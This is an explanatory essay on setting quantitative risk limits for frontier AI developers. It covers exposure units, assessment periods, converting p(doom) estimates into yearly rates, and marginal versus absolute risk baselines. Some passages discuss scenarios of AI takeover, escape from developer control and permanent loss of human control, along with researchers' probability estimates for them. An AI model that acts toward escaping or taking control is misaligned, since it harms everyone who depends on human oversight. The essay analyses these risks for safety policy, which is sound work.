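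If the forty releases are ten models with four close versions each, and the versions of a model share its weaknesses, the total risk could be as low as about 1.0%. A developer therefore has an incentive to describe its releases as nearly identical when someone adds up the risk, and as separate products when it wants a separate risk allowance for each.

A developer can just as easily split a single release. Suppose it estimates the risk of a new model at 0.27%, nearly three times the limit. It could release the model in three regions, a week apart, and treat each regional release as a separate decision with a risk of 0.09%, which is under the limit. By the end of the month, the same people would have the same model as after a single release, and the total risk would still be about 0.27%.

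A developer can do the same thing more slowly through updates. If it assesses only the risk that each update adds, ten updates that add 0.03% each all stay well below the limit, but together they add 0.3%. If it instead keeps one name for every version, a single estimate from the first release might cover years of updates that nobody has assessed.

A policy can block most of these moves by making the developer add up the risks of related releases. To decide which releases are related, the policy could use a rule from aviation. FAA guidance treats a set of failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that they are independent. Similarly, a developer could treat releases as one unless it can show that their risks are separate, so it would have to justify any extra allowance. The rule is hardly necessary with a limit per developer-year, because splitting a release doesn't increase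 the developer's allowance for the year.

### A year or a service life

A risk of death of 1 in 1,000,000 can be strict or lax depending on the period. The British nuclear regulator calls it broadly acceptable as a yearly risk. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, American air-pollution rules use the same figure for the general public's risk over a lifetime. Over 70 years the yearly figure adds up to about 70 in a million, so the pollution figure is about 70 times as strict. A lifetime is a natural period for substances that cause cancer, because the harm depends on a dose that builds up over decades.

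Koessler and colleagues note that a shorter period needs a stricter limit, since it covers a smaller share of the total risk. Longer periods cover more of the risk, but the risk over a short period is easier to assess. They suggest that 12 months might suit AI because it fits the yearly business cycle.

The European building code gives targets for both kinds of period. It states them as a reliability index, written β, which for a simple normally distributed safety margin is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and failure. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a higher index means a safer structure. *BS EN 1990* (2005), the British edition of the code, recommends these minimum values for three classes of building. The probabilities in brackets follow from the formula:

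| Example | 1-year target | 50-year target | 50 independent years at the 1-year target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm buildings that people rarely enter | 4.2 (1 in 75,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,100) | 1 in 1,500 |
| Homes and offices | 4.7 (1 in 770,000) | 3.8 (1 in 13,800) | 1 in 15,400 |
| Grandstands and concert halls | 5.2 (1 in 10 million) | 4.3 (1 in 117,000) | 1 in 201,000 |

The last column uses the formula for repeated trials, 1 − (1 − p)^50, which assumes that the years are independent. For homes and offices, the result is within about 10% of the code's 50-year target. The match is looser for the other classes. The code's target is somewhat stricter than the formula's result for farm buildings, and it allows 1.7 times as much risk as the formula's result for grandstands.

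Anyone who borrows these targets for AI should know that they apply to structural members such as a beam or a column, so their exposure unit is smaller than a building. A note in the code also describes the probabilities as notional. Engineers use them to calibrate designs and compare structures. The probabilities do not predict how often buildings fail, partly because they leave out human error.

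The code allows the conversion when the main uncertainty comes from loads whose yearly maxima are independent, such as the strongest wind of each year. Holický (2017) treats 4.7 over one year and 3.8 over fifty as the same level of reliability. de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023), in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*, object that real structures don't meet the condition. A bridge has the same strength and nearly the same weight every year, so one that is too weak in its first year is also too weak in its second.

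Dutch rules require a new bridge to have a reliability index of 4.3 over 100 years, which is an average failure risk of about 1 in 12 million per year. For a concrete bridge designed to that target, de Vries and colleagues found an index of 4.9 in the worst year, a risk of about 1 in 2 million, or about six times the average. The worst year comes at the beginning because a bridge that is too weak will probably fail early, so bridges that survive are likely to be strong.

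The same bridge can therefore pass under one period and fail under the other, and engineers disagree about which to use. *The target reliability of the eurocodes*, a Finnish conference paper, reports that the code doesn't specify the period, so engineers sometimes use one year and sometimes fifty. It concludes that they should use the service life. De Vries and colleagues prefer to require an acceptable risk in every year. They argue that if a bridge deteriorates or its traffic grows, a lifetime limit lets the low risk of the early years offset an unacceptable risk near the end.

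The second position suits AI better. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), from JRC, the European Commission's research service, makes clear that the code's concept of reliability assumes a planned service life. An AI model has no planned service life. Its developer might withdraw it after eight months or still be selling it years later.

A model's risk is also unlikely to stay constant. It may rise as users connect the model to more powerful tools or learn to get around its safeguards, and fall as the developer repairs those safeguards or defenders prepare. Suppose a model's yearly risks over five years are 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.10% and 0.30%. The total is about 0.48%, so the model meets a five-year limit of 0.5%, but its risk in the last year is three times the 0.1% a year that this limit averages out to.

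An assessor who has only a cumulative estimate can recover the yearly hazard rate with the formula that de Vries and colleagues use:

(P_i − P_(i−1)) / (1 − P_(i−1))

P_i is the chance that the event has happened by the end of year i. If an expert puts the chance of a disaster at 0.18% by the end of the fourth year and 0.48% by the end of the fifth, the hazard rate for the fifth year is 0.0030 / 0.9982, or about 0.30%.

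A yearly limit could tempt a developer to promise to withdraw a model after three months and count only a quarter of the yearly risk. The Dutch standard for existing structures prevents a similar move by requiring owners, in most cases, to assess a bridge as if it would last at least 15 more years, even if they expect it to last less. An AI policy could likewise set a minimum assessment period of one year for every model.

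### Harm in the year and harm from the year

"The risk in a year" can mean the chance that harm happens during the year, or the chance that the year's use of a model causes harm, whenever the harm happens. The two are nearly the same for a sudden power cut after a cyberattack, but they can differ for weapons. Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a 12-month window would leave it out.

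Suppose one year's use of a model creates a 0.30% chance of a biological attack: 0.02% in the same year, 0.08% in the next, 0.12% in the third and 0.08% in the fourth. If a 0.1% limit covers only attacks within 12 months, the model's risk is well below it, but if the limit covers all attacks that the year's use causes, the model's risk is three times the limit.

If use stayed the same every year, the two ways of counting would agree by the fourth year, when attacks from four years of use would overlap and the yearly chance of an attack would be 0.30%. That would be too late, because the developer would already have enabled the attacks. Growth makes the delay worse. If use and risk both double every year, the use in year four creates a 2.4% chance of an attack, but the chance that an attack happens that year is only 0.8%.

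Harm is harder to estimate when it is counted in the year it was caused, even if it occurs later. Nobody can check the estimate at the end of the year, and experts have to judge events further into the future. It is also harder to say that a model caused an attack if better models that could have given the same help are available by the time the attack happens. But a limit that covers only harm occurring within the year leaves out the slow, deliberate projects that worry biosecurity experts most, so the harder estimate is worth attempting.

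### Open weights and internal use

Risk long after release matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. A developer can repair, restrict or switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. Suppose a model carries a constant risk of 0.02% per year, a fifth of a 0.1% yearly limit. If the developer hosts it for two years and then retires it, the total risk is 0.04%. If people keep using downloaded copies for 30 years, the total is 1 − e^(−0.006), or about 0.6%.

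The trend matters even more than the starting value. If people find better ways to use the copies and the yearly risk doubles each year, it reaches 0.16% in the fourth year and exceeds the limit. The developer of a hosted model could respond in the third year, but the developer of an open model could only have acted before publishing it. If the yearly risk halves instead, perhaps because attackers move on to better models, the total never exceeds 0.04%. An assessor of an open release therefore has to forecast the risk for every future year, and a yearly limit should apply to the worst of those years as well as the first. The same applies if someone steals a model's weights.

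A limit per release starts to apply when the model reaches the public, but employees may have been using it for months by then, perhaps with fewer safeguards. A model that is never released would not count at all. Yet a model can cause harm without being released if it is stolen or acts outside its developer's control. A limit per release should therefore also apply from the first internal use. A limit per developer-year already includes that use.

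### The draft with a unit and a period

The invented developer chooses the developer-year as its unit and counts harm by the use that caused it. Its third draft reads:

> The risk that use of our models during any 12 months, including internal use, materially contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people must stay below 0.1%, even if the incident happens later. The risk for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50,000 people must stay below 0.0001%. If we publish a model's weights or somebody steals them, all later use counts towards the 12 months in which the publication or theft happened.

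"Any 12 months" is safer than "each calendar year", which would let the developer release one risky model on 31 December and another on 1 January. Under the last sentence, the open model with a 0.02% yearly risk fails, because its 30-year total of 0.6% now counts at once and is six times the 0.1% limit.

The figures haven't changed since the second draft, but the policy is now much stricter than it would be if the limit applied to each release. A developer that makes four equally risky releases a year, each in use for 12 months, can accept only about 0.025% risk from each. If the developer thinks that is too little, it can raise the limit to 0.4%, but it then has to publish the total risk it is asking others to accept.

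## Turning a one-off probability of AI catastrophe into a yearly rate

The invented developer's third draft limits risk over 12 months, but most of the best-known estimates of AI risk don't specify a period. Researchers and executives usually state them as a "p(doom)", shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. To compare such a figure with the developer's limit, or with the limits on nuclear plants, one must first convert it into a yearly rate. The arithmetic is simple, but finding out what the figure refers to is harder.

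### What the published figures leave out

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given one of the most widely quoted figures. In a 2025 CBS interview, he put the chance "that these things will take over" at 10% to 20% and called this a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. People might survive a takeover, and the quoted words contain no date. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* adds the word "eventually", but only in a paraphrase. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* instead gives a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades. The two versions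 are easy to mistake for one estimate because the percentages match.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied with one of ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

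The BBC's Newsnight then asked Hinton whether he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that assuming 1% would be "very foolish", and that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The interviewer supplied the decade, but Hinton said in the same interview that his own time frame had shrunk from 30–50 years to 10–20 and now to perhaps ten or less, as Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports. The older 30-year horizon therefore doesn't apply to his new answer. The question was also loosely worded, because a chance that AI *could* kill everyone literally means only a chance that it becomes able to.

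Other figures are vaguer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* includes a p(doom) estimate of 50% "given an undefined time period". Paul Christiano gave no number, but he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment.

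| Statement | Figure | Event | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton to CBS, 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | Missing | None stated |
| Hinton in The Conversation's version | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years | None stated |
| Hinton to the BBC, 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills everyone | 10 years, from the question | None stated |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills everyone | 10 years | None stated |
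| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Missing | None stated |
| Christiano, 2026 | Missing | Permanent loss of control | Missing | Superintelligence without more robust alignment |

When a speaker states no condition, the natural reading is that the figure already accounts for the chance that nobody builds such an AI and for efforts to prevent the disaster, though few speakers confirm this.

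### Five steps from a p(doom) to a yearly rate

1. Fix the event. A figure for takeover needs a further guess before it can become a figure for extinction. If a forecaster gives takeover 20% and thinks that half of all takeovers would kill everyone, the extinction figure is 10%.
2. Fix the horizon, including its start. Hubinger's decade ends in September 2036, so someone who quotes him in 2031 can't start a fresh ten years.
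3. Remove the condition or state it. Removing it means multiplying by the chance that the condition comes true.
4. Choose a hazard shape, meaning how the risk is distributed over the years.
5. Convert, then compound the result back over the whole horizon as a check.

The third step depends on who will use the figure. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that superintelligence kills everyone if somebody builds it, and a 60% chance that somebody builds it within 30 years. If the deaths would also come within the 30 years, and other routes to extinction are negligible, the unconditional probability of extinction in that period is 12%. A government planning for the next 30 years can use that figure. A company deciding whether to build the system should use 20%, because building it would make the condition true, and the chance that the company decides not to build doesn't reduce the risk of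 building.

For a constant hazard rate, the conversion is the formula for risk over time solved for the rate:

λ = −ln(1 − P) / T

If the probability of catastrophe over T years is P, the equivalent constant yearly rate is −ln(1 − P)/T. For a 10% probability over 30 years, this is 0.105/30, or about 0.35% a year. For 10% over five years, it is about 2.1% a year. Compounding either rate over its own period gives back about 10%.

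Dividing P by the number of years gives nearly the right yearly rate when P is small. A 10% risk over 30 years becomes 0.33% a year, which compounds to 9.5%. The error is large for pessimists' higher estimates. A 90% risk over ten years becomes 9% a year, which compounds to only 61%. The correct yearly rate is about 21%.

The choice of horizon usually matters more than this error. A 10–20% probability over 10 to 30 years converts to between 0.35% and 2.2% a year. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". A formula can't make a guess more precise, so a careful writer would report that range without further decimals.

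A constant rate is itself a strong assumption. Hubinger described the risk from existing models as "low" and located the danger in future systems that might improve themselves, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. His 10% therefore can't be spread evenly over the decade. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened before, for three shapes that all reach 10% after ten years:

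| Hazard shape | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.05% | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| Doubling every year | 0.01% | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| One dangerous event in year 5 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Compared with the doubling shape, the constant rate overstates the risk in the first year about a hundredfold and understates it in the last year about fivefold. A limit that applies to every year, like the developer's, needs to be compared with the risk in the worst year under whichever shape the assessor finds most plausible.

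### One dangerous step or many

The last row of that table reflects a common view of AI risk. On this view the danger lies in a single transition, the creation of AI much more capable than people, which either goes well or doesn't. Hinton told the BBC that there are two possible futures, one in which people learn to deal with the dangers before they get out of control and one in which they don't. A yearly rate misdescribes such a risk because the risk doesn't build up with time. If governments postponed the transition by ten years, a constant rate of 0.35% would add about 3.4% of risk during the delay, but the real risk in those years would be close to zero, and the transition might become safer if researchers used the time well.

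A yearly rate is also open to abuse, because a developer can make a 10% risk with no stated time horizon meet any yearly limit by spreading it over enough years. Over 1,054 years, it comes to 1 in 10,000 a year, the British nuclear limit for an individual, even though the people alive at the transition would face the whole 10%.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff estimates the risk from superhuman AI by looking at how often comparable events have ended badly. He treats some risks, such as extinction by asteroid, as yearly chances, and others as belonging to a one-time event, such as a new invention. For a threatening invention, his weighted average chance of extinction is about 4%. This figure depends heavily on his starting assumption, because no invention has caused human extinction yet. Converting it to a yearly rate also requires an estimate of when the invention will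 arrive. He calculated most of his measures both per year and per event, and considers the choice between them a judgment call.

Yearly rates allow AI risk to be compared with the limits regulators have set in other industries, many of which are yearly. A bare 10% can't be compared with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, which makes it hard to hold AI to the standards of other industries. This is a good argument for attaching a unit to every figure, but the unit needn't be a year. American launch rules, for instance, limit risk per launch, and a launch is a one-off step that somebody decides to take. They allow the person most at risk a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty. An AI transition with a 10% chance of killing everyone exceeds that limit by a factor of 100,000, and the comparison doesn't require a time horizon.

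Whether a yearly rate or a one-off probability is right depends partly on how many separate chances for disaster there are. A rate describes misuse by thousands of customers well, because the activity is repeated. It also works if ten developers cross the same dangerous point in ten different years, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster. The total probability is then 9.6%, and 1% a year is an accurate summary. But if the first developer to cross determines the outcome for everyone, perhaps because its system takes control or because the others copy a method that worked, there is only one chance, and a one-off probability for that event is the right form.

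The yearly figure also depends on what the person asking knows. If the transition is equally likely to come in any of the next 30 years and has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, an outsider today faces a risk of about 0.33% for each of those years. An insurer or a finance ministry could plan with that figure. The developer that is about to start the transition knows the date, so its figure for that year is 10%.

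Many real assessments will contain both one-off and steady yearly risks. In an invented example, a single transition carries a 5% risk and misuse adds a steady 0.1% a year. Over 30 years the total is 1 − 0.95 × e^(−0.03), or about 7.8%. That averages 0.27% a year, but the risk is 0.1% in 29 of the years and 5.1% in the year of the transition.

### Comparing extinction with nuclear and aviation limits

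After Hubinger's post, Axios pointed out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is broadly fair, but a passenger thinks of the risk on one flight, while Hubinger's figure covers a decade. For someone who takes 1,000 flights in ten years, a total risk of 10% is about 1 in 9,500 per flight. That sounds much smaller, but an airline with 1,000 flights a day would still lose an airplane every nine or ten days on average.

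Extinction is easier to compare with limits on individual risk, because if everyone dies, the yearly probability of extinction is also each person's yearly risk of death from it. With a world population of 8 billion, the comparison with the British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 and the broadly acceptable level of 1 in 1,000,000 looks like this:

| Extinction risk | Per year | Against 1 in 10,000 | Against 1 in 1,000,000 | Expected deaths per year |
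|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within 5 years | 2.1% | 210 times over | 21,000 times over | 167 million |
| 10% within 10 years | 1.05% | 105 times over | 10,500 times over | 84 million |
| 10% within 30 years | 0.35% | 35 times over | 3,500 times over | 28 million |
| Broadly acceptable level | 0.0001% | 100 times under | At the level | 8,000 |

The result holds even if the guess is much too high. If the true figure were 1% over 30 years, a tenth of Hinton's lowest estimate, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 3,000, still more than three times the British limit. At a constant yearly rate, the total probability of extinction over 30 years has to stay below about 0.3% to meet that limit and below 0.003% to count as broadly acceptable. Someone who thinks AI is safe enough by nuclear standards must therefore have a very low p(doom). Freitas-Groff's estimates of extinction by 2070 run from 1 in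 6 down to 1 in 10,000. Even the lowest is about 1 in 500,000 a year over 50 years, which is well inside the limit but twice the broadly acceptable level.

None of this applies directly to takeover. If a takeover would kill only some people, each person's risk of dying in it is the probability of takeover multiplied by their chance of being killed if it happens.

An individual risk limit is also a weak standard for extinction risk. Even at the broadly acceptable level, the 8,000 expected deaths a year all come from a tiny chance that everybody dies at once, and that figure omits everyone who would otherwise have been born later. The British criterion for large accidents, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, would allow only about 1 in 800 billion a year if extended with a slope of −1 to 8 billion deaths. Nobody designed that criterion for extinction, but the individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year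 is 80 million times more lenient than the extended version.

The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour is the hardest to compare with a yearly AI risk. Dividing a 0.35% yearly risk by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 4 in 10 million per hour, which is 400 times the aviation limit. But if the world's airliners fly 50 million hours a year, the same limit allows roughly a 5% yearly chance of the failure somewhere in the fleet, which is 14 times the 0.35% risk of AI extinction. Both calculations are useless because they compare a crash that kills a few hundred people with the death of everyone, and the limit covers one kind of failure, not the whole airplane. A passenger's own risk is a better basis for comparison. Someone who flies 50 hours a year has a 1 in 20 million yearly chance of dying from a failure exactly at the limit, and 0.35% is 70,000 times that.

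### Russell's one in a hundred million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) that he is looking for proof that companies can reduce "the annual risk of control loss to one in a hundred million". He contrasts this with the companies' admissions that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three.

Russell's limit of one in a hundred million is a yearly risk, but the risks the companies admit to, as he quotes them, have no stated period. Dividing one in ten by one in a hundred million suggests that the companies exceed the limit by a factor of ten million. If the one in ten covers 30 years, the yearly risk is about 350,000 times the limit, and if one in three covers ten years, it is about 4 million times the limit. The correction is large, but the companies would still be far over the limit. At Russell's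 limit, the total risk would take about 10.5 million years to reach 10%.

Russell's description of his figure as "in line with nuclear reactor requirements" is harder to accept. His limit is 10,000 times stricter than the American limit on core damage, 1,000 times stricter than the French one, and 100 times stricter than the level of individual risk that the British regulator calls broadly acceptable. A better defence of the number is that losing control of AI could be far worse than a damaged reactor core. If losing control killed everyone, a probability of one in a hundred million a year would mean 80 expected deaths a year.

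The proposal would need more work before anyone could enforce it. "Control loss" might mean a single escaped model or the end of human government, and it is unclear whether the limit of one in a hundred million applies to each company or to all of them combined. No record of past incidents could confirm a probability that small. A company would have to argue for it from the design of its system, as engineers do for failures too rare to observe, and Russell complains that no company has such an argument.

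### The draft with a rule for one-off steps

The developer's third draft already counts later harm towards the 12 months of use that caused it, but it leaves a gap. The developer plans to let a model train its successors without human approval, and its assessors put the chance that this step ever leads to an incident with more than 50,000 casualties at 0.002%. A manager points out that the successors will be in use for 30 years, divides, and gets about 0.00007% a year, safely under the limit of 0.0001%. The full figure is 20 times the limit. The fourth draft extends both limits from "use of our models" to "training or use of our models" and adds:

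> If we take a step that creates a lasting risk and that we cannot reliably reverse, all of that risk counts towards the 12 months in which we take it.

The developer also has to reconcile its policy with its staff's public statements. Its chief scientist has told an interviewer that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. At a constant rate, that is a 1.05% risk per year from the whole industry, about 10,500 times the developer's limit for its largest incidents. Even if the developer accounts for only a hundredth of that risk, its share is about 100 times its limit. So either the scientist's estimate is far too high or the developer is already breaking its policy.

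## Absolute risk, or the increase over a baseline

The invented developer's fourth draft sets a 0.1% limit on the risk that its models "materially contribute" to an incident. Suppose a group has a 0.20% chance of carrying out a chemical attack with search engines and textbooks, and a 0.25% chance with the model's help. If the attack happens, the model will have contributed to it, so the developer has to count the whole 0.25% and exceeds its limit. But the model raised the risk by only 0.05 percentage points. The developer has to decide whether to limit the total risk or the increase.

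The 0.05 points are the marginal risk, measured against a baseline in which the group doesn't have the model. The absolute risk, the total from all causes, is at least 0.25%, because other people might attempt a similar attack without using the model.

### The case for each measure

Marginal risk measures only the part of the risk that a developer can change. If the world already faces a 1% yearly chance of a large attack from causes unrelated to AI, a developer couldn't meet an absolute limit of 0.1% even by closing down. Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. They distinguish these from dangers that AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control. For dangers of the second kind, the two measures agree if the baseline contains no AI, because the baseline risk is then zero.

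Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explain that there is little evidence for the absolute probability of catastrophes because they are rare and depend heavily on context. A comparison can still be meaningful when both probabilities are uncertain. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, make a similar case for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. A full evaluation would require the correct answers for both the old and new processes, but outcomes may come late, cost too much to check or never become known. Sometimes people consider the old process safe only because they have used it for years.

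Risk modellers often estimate the baseline before they add AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates every parameter of a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports. At least one expert in the field reviews each whole scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models cyberattacks ranging from phishing to espionage. It compares a world where AI gives attackers no significant help with one where every attacker in the scenario uses it fully. The difference is therefore the added risk after attackers have learned to use AI, which may be well above the added risk in the first month after a release.

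Subtracting the baseline removes some errors but not others. If an assessor overlooks a kind of attack that the model doesn't affect, both estimates are too low by the same amount, so the difference is still right. If the assessor assumes twice as many attackers as there really are, both estimates double, and so does the difference.

Absolute risk matters because it is the risk people bear. A 3% yearly chance of a disaster is equally dangerous whether one company added all of it or many each added a little. A government also needs the total to decide how much to spend on hospitals, vaccines and cyber defence. But no single developer controls the total, so an absolute limit doesn't determine who has to cut back when the risk exceeds it.

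A developer's own policy should therefore limit marginal risk, but the developer should also publish its estimate of absolute risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, already commits the company to publishing regular Risk Reports, which must analyse the absolute risk that remains for each threat after safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the reports as covering both overall and marginal risk.

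### Percentage points instead of percent

Koessler and colleagues want limits on marginal risk to be set in absolute terms, such as percentage points or deaths. Their example is a 5% rise in deaths, which matters far more for heart attacks than for shark attacks. A relative limit would treat the two rises as equal. If heart attacks kill 8 million people a year and sharks kill 10, a 5% rise means 400,000 extra deaths a year from heart attacks and one extra death every two years from sharks.

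Careless wording can also make it unclear whether a limit refers to a relative increase or to an increase in percentage points. "The model must not raise the risk by more than 5%" could allow a 1% risk to rise to 1.05% or to 6%, and the second increase is a hundred times larger.

Limits in percentage points make marginal risk harder to measure, because experiments often give a ratio. Suppose a trial finds that volunteers with access to a model are twice as likely to complete the steps of a simulated attack, and that real attackers would benefit by the same ratio. If the yearly baseline risk is 0.05%, the model adds 0.05 points, which is within a 0.1-point limit. If the baseline is 0.5%, it adds 0.5 points, five times the limit. The trial doesn't measure the baseline, so the assessor still needs to estimate it in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues accept this and note that someone has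 to estimate the baseline before defining the threshold.

A relative limit can work if the baseline is large and well measured. Under one of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby face from other causes. If that risk is 5 in 10,000 a year, the plant may add 1 in 2 million a year. The baseline comes from car crashes, falls and other common accidents, which kill enough people each year to give reliable statistics. A badly run reactor elsewhere would barely change it. No comparable statistics exist for engineered pandemics.

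### Five baselines

The choice of baseline alone can determine whether a model meets the threshold. In a hypothetical example, a developer is allowed to add at most 0.25 percentage points to the yearly risk of a major cyberattack, and its new model would bring that risk to 2.0%. The table shows the yearly risk if attackers had nothing better than each baseline.

| Baseline | Yearly risk | Increase from the new model | Result |
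|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1.0% | 1.0 points | Fails |
| Best models of 2023 | 1.2% | 0.8 points | Fails |
| Developer's last model | 1.8% | 0.2 points | Passes |
| Competitor's best model | 1.9% | 0.1 points | Passes |

A baseline without modern AI captures everything that AI adds, but it is out of date because attackers and defenders both use AI now. Data on how attacks went without AI also gets older every year.

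A baseline fixed at a past date has some of the same problems. In a June 2025 report on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that fixed standards are consistent and clear, but objects that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as new criminal groups forming or laboratory equipment getting cheaper. A developer can answer this objection by fixing only the AI models at the past date, so that the baseline includes today's criminals, defences and laboratory prices but no newer models. Anthropic uses a baseline like this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, comparing against what a team could do with only the best models of 2023.

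The developer's previous model is the easiest baseline to use, because evaluators can run the same tests on both models. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, as an example. Such a comparison shows what changed between versions, but not how dangerous the earlier version already was.

Using a competitor's model as the baseline makes a developer's limit depend on what the competitor does. If the competitor in the table released a more dangerous model, the developer's measured increase in risk would fall even if its own product stayed the same.

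Human performance, the fifth baseline, is missing from the table because it compares skills and doesn't directly give a yearly risk. It suits jobs that AI takes over from people, such as reading X-rays, where the organisation can compare human and AI error rates. It is a poor baseline for misuse, because a model that knows less biology than the best experts can still add a lot of risk when very few of those experts want to help terrorists. Anthropic's weapons threshold deals with this by treating expertise as scarce. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

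Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems and might include only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which kind they use. Without that information, readers of the table could not tell whether the model passes. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers name their baseline, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

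### How small increases add up

If the baseline moves with every release, risk can grow indefinitely. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk without modern AI is 1%, that each release adds 0.2 percentage points, and that the limit is 0.25 points.

| Release | Yearly risk | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the fixed 1% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.2 points, passes | 0.2 points, passes |
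| 2 | 1.4% | 0.2 points, passes | 0.4 points, fails |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.2 points, passes | 1.0 points, fails |
| 10 | 3.0% | 0.2 points, passes | 2.0 points, fails |

If the developer compares each release with the previous model, all ten pass and the risk triples, whereas comparing them with the fixed baseline would require it to stop at release 2 or add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual growth "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

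A relative limit would make the drift worse. If each release could raise the risk by 20% over the previous model, the first could still add 0.2 points, but each later one could add more, and ten releases could raise the risk from 1% to 6.2%.

Critics of marginal risk also object that a developer can evade the limit by taking smaller steps. Suppose its next model would add 0.6 points, more than twice the limit. The developer could instead release three successive versions over the same period, each adding 0.2 points. All three would pass, and the public would have the same final model on the same day. A limit on the increase over the previous model therefore restricts the size of each step, but not the total increase or how quickly it accumulates. Counting per developer-year doesn't solve this if the baseline resets after every release.

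One remedy is to cap the rate of increase, for example at 0.25 percentage points in any 12 months, however many releases the developer makes. The three small steps would then exceed the cap together if they all came within a year. A rate cap gives defenders time to adapt but doesn't limit the final level, so a policy that uses one also needs a fixed ceiling. At 0.25 points a year, a 1% risk can reach 3.5% after ten years, or sooner if several developers each have their own allowance.

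European transport regulators have a stricter rule with a moving baseline. The French principle "globally at least as good" requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Each new system can become the baseline for the next, as in the drift example, but the permitted increase is zero, so risk can't rise. Release 1 would fail this test because it adds 0.2 points.

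The French rule would be hard to apply to AI models. A new train does much the same job as the old one, so engineers can make it safer without giving anything up. A new AI model usually has more abilities than its predecessor, including some dangerous ones, so the developer would need stronger safeguards to keep the risk at the same level. The rule also assumes that the existing risk is acceptable. Still, it shows that a moving baseline is dangerous only when the threshold allows an increase over it.

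### Safety policies that refer to competitors

Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The wording varied widely.

| Company and version | Reference to other models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
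| OpenAI, April 2025 | Could adjust its safeguards in a similar case, subject to conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust security levels if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Counts a threat as critical only if it would not occur without this particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers what the model adds to existing tools, including models anyone can download |
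| Amazon, February 2025 | Considers what the model adds to public research and existing tools |

The count of six is somewhat generous, because Amazon's only example of an existing tool is internet search, and Williams and colleagues concede that its policy contains little about other models. OpenAI's policy is the most detailed. It lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did, finds that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announces the change publicly. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to show this. These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but how far it can weaken its safeguards still depends on what the least careful developer does.

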